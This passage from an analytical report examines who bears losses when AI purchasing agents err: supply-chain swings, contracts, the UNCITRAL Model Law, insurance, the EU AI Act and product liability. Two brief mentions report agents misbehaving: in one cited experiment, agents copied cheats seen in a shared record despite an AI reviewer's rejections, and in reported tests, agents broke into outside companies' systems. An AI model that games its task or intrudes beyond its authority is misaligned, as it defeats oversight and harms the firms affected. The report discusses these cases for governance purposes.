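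| Joint incident reviews | The firms affected, with their lawyers and insurers | What a firm admits could support a claim against it |
| Shared rules for trading agents | Buyers and sellers at every link, probably led by the largest buyers or a trade body | Large firms prefer their own rules, and small ones may lack the staff to follow any |
| A common event record | Every firm in the chain and whoever runs the record | Figures on demand and stock weaken a firm's position in price talks |
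| A coordinator who answers for the network | Every firm whose orders the coordinator could change | Each gives up control of its stock to someone with other interests |
| A common compensation fund | Every member, on both contributions and payments | Firms with steady orders would pay for erratic ones |

An automatic pause holds any order that differs sharply from recent ones until a person reviews it. If the fan companies paused every order more than 50% above the previous month's average, the dealer's order of 130 would go through, but the wholesaler's order of 190 would be held. Someone at the wholesaler could then phone the dealer and learn that customers had bought only 10 more fans. The pause has to be short, because firms that expect delays order further ahead. If every delivery took three weeks instead of two, and each agent added three times the change in demand to its order, the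 factory's order would rise from 370 to 740.

A joint review combines the decision records of all the firms involved, so that investigators can replay the episode with one firm's rule changed at a time. The review could show the dealer, the wholesaler and the factory that each had tripled the swing, which none could see from its own records. Firms will speak more freely if they agree in advance not to use the findings in claims against each other, though a firm with a large loss may not want to give up its claim.

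The most useful shared rule might simply require each agent to split its order into continuing demand and a single top-up of stock. The dealer would then send "110 plus 20" instead of 130, the wholesaler would order 150, and the factory would order 170 instead of 370. The rule works only if buyers are honest, and in a shortage a buyer has a reason to present a top-up as lasting demand. So far, large companies have been setting their own terms for outside agents. In October 2026, Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) introduced a gateway and terms for consumers' shopping agents, and PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) reports that retailers are each deciding how, or whether, to let such agents in. If manufacturers do the same, a supplier with ten customers may have to follow ten sets of rules.

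A common event record could have the same effect as the split order by showing every firm what the final customers bought. It would also give an inquiry one account of events instead of four. In the beer game, telling agents the current week's customer demand cut total costs by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. The more advanced models did worse when they were also given five weeks of history and an analysis. Companies could therefore share one number and keep the rest private, which should make agreement easier. Sharing won't remove the swings entirely. In the fan example the factory still orders 170 motors, and *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) cites Croson and Donohue's finding that sharing stock information reduced the bullwhip effect among human players but didn't end it.

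Two of the experiments suggest how to design such a record. In early games, Amar's software treated a failed call to the model as an order for zero units, so a technical fault looked like a fall in demand. The record should therefore distinguish an agent that chose not to order from one that never decided. Vaid's results give a reason to keep agents from reading each other's past conduct in the record. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat in the record, 59 of the 172 agents that saw one went on to cheat. The practical obstacle, which predates AI, is that most companies in a chain still use incompatible systems, as PYMNTS's *Supply Chains Are Learning to Think and Act on Their Own* observes.

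A coordinator would give the motor maker somebody to complain to. The beer game's coordinator was an agent that could see the whole chain but only passed on information. Whoever has to answer for the swings would also need the power to change orders, as a decision owner does. The largest buyer is the most likely candidate, since it has the most influence and often the best view of demand, but it also has the strongest reason to solve its own problems at its suppliers' expense. Suppliers already distrust automated bargaining. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* reports that suppliers hoping to win new business often suspect that buyers use it only to push down the existing supplier's price.

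A compensation fund would pay the motor maker without anyone having to prove fault. A flat charge would give members no reason to order more steadily. A better fund would charge each firm according to how much it magnifies the swings in the orders it receives. The dealer, the wholesaler and the factory would then pay equally, but any of them could pay less by smoothing its orders. To calculate the charge, the fund would need to know what orders each firm received and sent on, so the members would first have to agree on at least a basic common record.

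## Who bears the loss under contracts and the law?

A company that loses money on an agent's decision has to rely on its contracts, insurance and the law, because compensation funds for erratic orders are only an idea so far. Contracts matter most, because a bad order usually costs money without injuring anyone. The pump maker bought the castings from a foundry and the agent from a software firm, and it would like one of them to bear the €60,000 loss.

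### Why the foundry gets its money

The foundry has delivered 8,000 castings and wants €160,000. The pump maker could object that nobody at the company decided to buy that many, but in most places the objection fails.

Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. In Massachusetts's version, the General Court's *Section 14* allows two companies' software to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the software did. Ordinary contract law still determines the terms.

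UNCITRAL (2024), the United Nations commission on trade law, has drafted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has no force until a country enacts it. In a working paper, UNCITRAL (2024) explains that it can be hard to trace an AI system's output to the will of a particular party, which has led people to question whether such contracts are valid. The Model Law removes the need to do so by attributing an action to whoever uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. A surprising result does not by itself change this attribution.

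UNCITRAL's guide to the law lists facts that can help identify the user, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefits from the action. Most of these facts suggest that the pump maker is the user, even though an integrator configured the agent. The user does not have to know about each step the system takes. Even if the order is treated as the pump maker's, the pump maker may not be the one who finally pays for a mistake, because it keeps any claim it has against the firm that designed, configured or ran the agent.

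Even if the agent had exceeded the €50,000 limit, the pump maker probably could not have relied on that limit against the foundry, because the foundry had never seen it. If the pump maker had sent the limit in a signed delegation token, as South and colleagues propose, the foundry would have found it harder to insist on an order above the limit.

Countries that enact the Model Law can add an exception for unexpected actions. Under this exception, a seller cannot rely on an order if the buyer could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the buyer did not expect it. An order for 8 million castings would surely meet both conditions. The order for 8,000 probably meets neither, since the agent followed its demand data, and a foundry may take a doubled order as a sign of growth. A salesperson who knew that the pump maker had bought 4,000 at a time for years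 would have more reason for suspicion, but the pump maker would still have to meet the first condition.

### What courts have done with automated mistakes

A Singapore case shows how a court can handle a mistake when software acts for both sides. In 2017 a fault stopped outside prices from reaching the trading platform of Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange. A program belonging to the trading firm B2C2 then sold a cryptocurrency to other customers at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

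In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the contracts were valid and that Quoine had no right to cancel the trades. A buyer can sometimes escape a contract if the seller knew the buyer was making a mistake. A program can't know that, so the court asked what B2C2's programmer had known or expected. Most judges found that the programmer had not set out to exploit mistakes. One judge disagreed, and would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing those prices.

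The pump maker would probably lose under either approach. Whoever set up the foundry's sales software presumably knew nothing about a double count, and a person who saw an order for twice the usual quantity would not have found it absurd. However, B2C2's program always gave the same output for the same input. If an agent's behaviour varies, judges may learn little about a particular order from what its programmer expected, and they may need a different test.

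Companies have also had little success blaming their software. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount for bereaved travellers. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 1972 an American appeals court held the insurer State Farm to a policy that its computer had reinstated by mistake.

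Reed and colleagues describe a similar defence from the Dutch tax authority, whose scoring system had flagged thousands of benefit applicants from minorities for suspected fraud. The authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection regulator rejected this. In each of these disputes, the organisation chose to use the system and had to accept the consequences. None of them concerned a factory's orders, but the reasoning does not depend on the industry.

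### Agreeing in advance which orders count

Companies can write their own rules for automated orders without waiting for legislation. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft terms for this. The European Law Institute is developing the terms with UNCITRAL and had not approved the May 2026 draft. Under most versions of the main term, a company that uses an agent can escape an "unexpected outcome". The draft offers three definitions of that phrase, and the choice between them would matter a great deal in the castings order.

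| An outcome is unexpected if it... | Result for the castings order |
|---|---|
| falls outside the parameters or purposes set in the contract | Unexpected if the contract had capped purchases, say at 5,000 castings a month |
| is one that the parties could not reasonably expect | Probably not unexpected, since the agent bought the quantity in its data |
| departs from the parameters or objectives that the user set | Probably not unexpected, since each order was within the €50,000 setting |

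A cap in the contract is the clearest choice, because the foundry's software can check it before accepting an order. But it would create a new risk for the pump maker, since another draft term makes each company promise that its system's settings match the contract. If the pump maker agreed to a monthly cap and its integrator then applied it to each order, the pump maker would break that promise, and the foundry might claim for wasted work.

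Three of the four versions of the main term also require prompt notice to the other side. In one of these, a company that gives notice late is bound by the order after all. Because the planner did not open the daily summary, the pump maker could easily have missed its chance to give notice in time.

The foundry has good reason to resist such terms, because it did nothing wrong and may already have poured the metal by the time it hears that the order was a mistake. A fair compromise would let the pump maker cancel within a day, before the foundry starts work, and require it to pay the foundry's costs if it cancels later.

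### What the software firm's contract covers

Unless the foundry agrees to take castings back, the pump maker can recover money only from whoever supplied or configured the agent. According to Foley, standard contracts for AI software limit this recovery by capping liability, usually at the fees paid (often a single year's subscription), and by excluding consequential loss. Consequential loss roughly means knock-on harm, such as profit lost while a production line stands idle, but its exact meaning varies between countries and contracts.

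Foley's four hypothetical failures run into these obstacles in different ways.

| Failure | What it costs | What the contract should settle |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated data lead to excess orders | Storage, write-downs and disputes over cancellation | Who checks the data, and whether surplus stock counts as consequential loss |
| Outdated data lead the agent to cut reserve stock, and the line stops | Lost production, missed deliveries and premium freight | An exception to the exclusion, since lost production is a typical consequential loss |
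| A data lag leads to needless air freight | The freight bill | The sum above which the agent must ask a person |
| A rerouted shipment spoils | The goods, and possibly claims from people they harm | An indemnity for claims by outsiders |

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's loss, in this case what the manufacturer owes to third parties. It would not cover the pump maker's own €60,000 loss, because no third party has made a claim.

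To see what the other clauses are worth, suppose the integrator also supplied the software for €30,000 a year, under a contract that caps its liability at one year's fee. Suppose also that a court or arbitrator divides the loss by the Shapley values worked out earlier: €31,000 to the feed, €17,500 to the limit and €11,500 to the planner. The pump maker bears the share for its own planner in every case.

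| Contract terms | Integrator pays | Pump maker bears |
|---|---|---|
| The integrator answers only for the limit | €17,500 | €42,500 |
| The integrator must also check the feed for duplicates | €30,000 | €30,000 |
| The same, with a cap of three years' fees | €48,500 | €11,500 |
| The contract excludes the cost of surplus stock | €0 | €60,000 |

The cap makes no difference in the first row, because the integrator's share is already below €30,000. A clause about data quality is worth €12,500 to the pump maker under the low cap and €31,000 under the higher one, so the pump maker benefits from negotiating the two together. The exclusion matters more than either, since it can reduce the payment to nothing. The pump maker would argue that unwanted stock is the direct and obvious result of a faulty purchasing system, but an exclusion that names surplus stock would defeat that argument.

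In some legal systems, a court might not divide the loss, because a customer that proves a breach of a strict promise can recover its full loss even if its own carelessness contributed. The integrator would then owe €60,000, which the cap would reduce to €30,000. If the loss were divided, but the contract applied the cap to the whole loss first, the integrator's share for the limit would fall from €17,500 to €8,750.

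The pump maker also has to prove a breach. If the specification said only "limit of €50,000", the integrator can reply that it installed that limit. Foley advises manufacturers to document authority limits and include them in the vendor agreement. For the castings, adding "in total, over any 30 days" would have been worth thousands of euros. Foley also recommends a right to accessible decision logs and cooperation with audits. Without these, a customer may be unable to show whose work caused a wrong order.

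Foley also suggests that the contract require the vendor to provide a manual override for stopping the agent, and specify who pays if the override is unavailable. If a manager at the pump maker had noticed the first order and tried to pause the agent, but the override had failed, the vendor could fairly be asked to pay for the next three orders.

Foley argues that a vendor whose system acts without human approval should accept a realistic cap on its liability. Vendors have a serious objection, which is that one faulty update could harm all their customers at once. For example, a vendor with 100 customers who each pay €30,000 a year has yearly revenue of €3 million. If an update made every customer's agent buy too much in the same week, and each customer lost €60,000, the losses would total €6 million, twice the vendor's yearly revenue. Without a cap, the vendor would have to charge much more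 or risk bankruptcy, which would leave its customers uncompensated.

This argument supports some cap, but not necessarily one year's fee for every kind of mistake. The vendor controls whether its software enforces a limit correctly and can test this cheaply, so it could accept a higher cap on losses from enforcement failures. It has less control over a customer's demand data, so a low cap on losses caused by that data seems reasonable unless the customer has paid the vendor to check it.

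The pump maker is unlikely to recover much from its own staff. Many countries limit what an employer can claim from an employee who made an ordinary mistake, and neither the planner nor whoever maintains the feed could easily pay €60,000. The company therefore bears the part of the loss that results from their work, whatever it concludes about blame.

### What insurance adds

Ordinary business insurance would not help much with the castings. A general liability policy pays when the policyholder injures someone else or damages their property. Here the castings are undamaged, and only the company that bought them has lost anything.

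Such a policy is more useful if an agent's decision causes an injury, but insurers have started to limit this cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. A manufacturer whose insurer adds one could be uninsured for an accident it assumed was covered. It should check whether the exclusion applies to an agent that only places orders.

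Other insurers sell cover designed for AI. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has offered policies since 2018 that pay when an AI system performs worse than promised. The insurer and the buyer have to agree on how to measure good performance. That is fairly easy for software that spots defective parts in photographs, since people can check the photographs, but harder for a purchasing agent. The pump maker's agent bought exactly what its data called for, so an insurer could say that it performed perfectly.

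Like software vendors, insurers face the risk that many customers will lose money at once. An error in a widely used model can affect hundreds of companies on the same day, whereas a fire at one factory does not make a fire at another more likely. An insurer will therefore want to know which model an agent uses and what limits apply to it. A manufacturer with a good agent register can answer quickly and may be able to negotiate a lower premium.

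### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that supply or use AI, and authorities can fine those that break them. The Act mostly doesn't cover the castings agent, because its most detailed duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Even if it did, any fine would go to public funds and would not repay the pump maker.

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists the main high-risk uses, including safety components in products and critical infrastructure, and tools for managing workers. Ordinary purchasing is not on the list. The table applies these categories to a factory.

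| Use | Likely treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering castings | Not high-risk | It concerns stock, not safety or people's rights |
| Assigning jobs to machines | Usually not high-risk | Its purpose is to make production more efficient |
| Assigning tasks to workers based on how fast each one works | High-risk | It manages workers according to their individual behaviour |
| Preventing dangerous pressure in a boiler | High-risk if the boiler also needs an independent safety assessment | It is a safety component of a regulated product |
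| Stopping a press when a hand enters it | Mainly under machinery law | Legislators moved machinery out of most of the Act's direct rules in 2026 |

The European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), narrows the meaning of "safety component". Systems meant only for automation, performance optimisation or convenience do not fulfil a safety function, even inside a regulated product. But a provider cannot avoid the high-risk duties just by labelling a system this way. According to the law firm Cooley, such systems are exempt from those duties if their failure would not endanger health or safety. An agent that postpones maintenance on a press to save money would therefore need closer assessment.

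The amendment also delayed the high-risk rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as worker management and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Cooley explains that companies needed technical standards to show compliance, and these were not ready.

Once the rules apply, the pump maker will take on duties it does not have for castings if it uses an agent to assign workers to machines by their speed. Article 12 of the Act requires the provider to build in automatic logging. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it.

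Article 26 covers the company that uses the system. Reed and colleagues summarise its main duties as following the instructions, providing competent oversight, ensuring input data quality, monitoring the system and keeping its logs, and suspending it if risks emerge. They regard most of these as duties of care, which a company can meet even if harm occurs, but they treat the duty to suspend as absolute. The pump maker must keep the logs it controls for at least six months and tell the affected workers beforehand that it will use the system.

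Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the firms that supply its tools, components and services, specifying what information, technical access and help they will give. The 2026 amendment adds fines for breaking this rule. A company can also become a provider under Article 25 without meaning to. For example, the pump maker might buy an agent designed to schedule machines and then use it to allocate work according to each employee's performance. This change of purpose would make the system high-risk, so the pump maker would take on the provider's duties as well as its own.

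A high-risk system that is on the market before the relevant date comes under the new duties only if its design later changes significantly. According to Cooley, this exemption covers a whole type and model, so a vendor can keep selling identical copies after the date. Companies therefore have a reason to buy early and avoid major updates, which could leave some factories with older and less safe software.

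Although the castings agent isn't high-risk, the pump maker must still take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. A short course might have taught the planner what can be missed when a summary goes unread, but it would not have corrected the limit.

Reed and colleagues criticise the Act for encouraging box-ticking. A regulator can easily verify that a company tested its system or completed its documents, but these steps improve safety only if legislators guessed correctly which ones prevent harm. The pump maker could have a log, a named overseer and a limit, and still buy 8,000 castings. Since its agent only buys parts, the company would do better to copy the duty to check input data, which addresses the double count, than to adopt all the Act's duties.

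### When a bad decision injures somebody

Suppose the pump maker's agent buys a cheaper alloy that nobody checks. A pump housing cracks in a family's home, scalding the owner and ruining the kitchen floor. The owner has no contract with the software firm and perhaps none with the pump maker, so product liability law becomes important.

According to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products* page, consumers in the EU have been able to claim compensation for damage from defective products since 1985. A new directive, 2024/2853, updates the rules. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. The injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but need not show that anyone was careless. The homeowner could claim from the pump maker for the burns and the floor,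 and the maker could not use the agent's choice of alloy as a defence.

*Agents IA* (2026), from the French AI news site ActuIA, explains that the directive now treats software as a product, and a company that develops an AI agent or sells it under its own brand as a manufacturer. The company is liable to victims even if it was not at fault, and it cannot use a contract clause to avoid that liability. In principle, the homeowner could therefore sue the agent's provider too, but would have to prove that the purchasing software was defective and that this defect led to the burns. Suing the company that made the pump would be much simpler.

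The directive does not cover businesses' own losses. Under Articles 5 and 6, only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, as well as data used for professional purposes. If the same pump flooded a workshop, the workshop's owner would have to rely on a contract or ordinary negligence law. The loss from the surplus castings falls outside the directive because the pump maker is a company and because it lost only money.

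The directive doesn't cover financial losses for individuals either. ActuIA reports that in October 2026 JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear the losses if they gave their login details to an AI agent.

Under these rules, the pump maker cannot limit by contract what it owes the homeowner, but the software firm can limit what it owes the pump maker. If the burns and repairs cost €200,000 and the €30,000 cap applies, the pump maker bears at least €170,000, even if the agent's software was entirely at fault. An indemnity for injury claims, with its own higher cap, is worth more to the pump maker than a slightly higher cap on losses from surplus stock.

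From January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require manufacturers to assess a machine's risks and show that it is safe before selling it. The Regulation covers most powered equipment with moving parts, which would normally include a motor-driven pump. If software performs a safety function, the machine must also record data about safety-related decisions and keep them for a year. Accident investigators will therefore have some evidence of what the software did, although manufacturers collect the data to demonstrate compliance, not to settle compensation claims.

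According to EUROGIP, a French workplace safety body, the 2026 amendment aims to spare makers of AI-equipped machines from needing separate assessments under the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI safety components to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028, under powers set out in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026).

None of this makes the purchasing agent a safety component. But if the cheaper alloy makes the pump unsafe, the pump maker has broken its duties under machinery law, regardless of how it chose the metal. The chief engineer's approval of any change of alloy therefore protects against a breach of those duties as well as a wasted purchase.

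### The law that the EU withdrew

The directive on defective products leaves out many losses, including nearly all those that purchasing agents cause. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have allowed courts to order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Under certain conditions, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault caused the AI system's harmful output, unless the company showed otherwise. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

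On 22 October 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems during tests, members of the European Parliament debated whether to revive the withdrawn AI liability rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the debate divided the parties supporting the Commission's president. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared a harmful AI system to an exploding phone charger, for which people would hold the manufacturer liable. She wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI.

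On the other side, Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the 2026 amendment, said that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which have yet to take effect. She accused the Socialists and Greens of "screaming for more regulation". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had taken a similar view earlier that month. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that she repeatedly said the Act was enough to address the risks of autonomous agents.

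The split was not entirely between left and right. In the same interview, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, named Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, among the members who had spoken about gaps in the law. Uuk said that neither the public nor European businesses were fully protected when large AI companies ran experiments that caused harm.

Kokalari's argument is stronger for preventing harm than for compensating it. Regulators can use the AI Act to demand safer systems, but a company that loses money cannot recover it from them. Her point about timing is more persuasive, because legislators will know more about what is missing once the high-risk rules have been in force for a year or two. But anyone harmed before then has to rely on existing national law.

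The new product rules already treat software much like a phone charger when it injures a person, which weakens Van Sparrentak's comparison. But those rules exclude some harms, such as a company's financial losses, and don't cover AI systems that a developer is still testing and has not put on the market. A factory that had to close for a week because another company's test agent broke into its computers would have good reason to want the new law.

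The pump maker would gain very little from the withdrawn proposal, which covered claims outside contract, because its dispute with the integrator is about a contract. The proposal's disclosure rules also concerned high-risk systems, and a castings agent is not one. A revived law could be broader, but for ordinary purchasing losses a company would still benefit more from spending a little time on its software contract.

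### Dividing duties along the chain

The proposal from Reed and colleagues to weigh what each supplier contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented offers another way to assign duties. Applied to the castings order, these four criteria might look like this:

| Company | Contribution | Knowledge | Control | Chance to prevent the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump maker | Ran the faulty feed and left the summary unread | Knew its usual demand | Could pause or restrict the agent | High |
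| Integrator | Applied the limit to each order | Knew how the limit worked | Could change the setting before launch | High |
| Software provider | Sold a system that allowed a per-order limit | Could foresee that orders add up | Could offer a limit on the total | Moderate |
| Model provider | Supplied the model that planned the orders | Probably did not know about the castings | None over the feed or the limit | Low |

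This gives a sensible ranking, and it includes the software provider, which was left out when the loss was divided between the feed, the limit and the planner. It does not give amounts, because the criteria have no weights and can conflict. For example, a model provider might know that its model often splits large purchases but have no control over any customer's limits. Reed and colleagues designed the approach for regulators, who can impose different duties on different companies without dividing a loss.

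Such duties could reach suppliers through contracts. British financial regulators require banks to ensure that firms providing outsourced services disclose important developments, cooperate with the regulator and allow access to data and premises. Many of those firms now offer special terms to financial customers, because banks could not otherwise buy from them. No comparable regulator oversees how a pump maker buys castings. A trade association could publish standard terms instead, and a vendor would find them harder to refuse if most of its customers asked for them.

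Any rule that bases liability on what a company knew can reward ignorance. Reed and colleagues warn that a company that monitors carefully creates evidence against itself, while one that barely monitors can plausibly say it didn't know. The pump maker's decision record shows that nobody opened the summary, but a competitor without such records could hide the same failure. Regulators and courts can reduce this problem by applying Hu and colleagues' test of what a company should have known and by treating missing records as a fault.

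There also has to be a way to tell when an agent has performed badly. Reed and colleagues suggest, as a workable standard for now, that an AI system should do at least as well as a person would in the same situation. Experienced people in the field can then judge its work, as doctors judge other doctors. Many buyers would have asked about customer order 5518 being listed twice, so the agent may have fallen short even though it followed its instructions and passed every limit check.

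A manufacturer could put the same standard in its software contract. The pump maker might then have a claim for the agent's failure to notice the double count, which it would not have under a promise that the software will work as documented. The two companies would need to agree on a test, such as giving the demand data to five experienced buyers and seeing whether most of them spot the duplicate.
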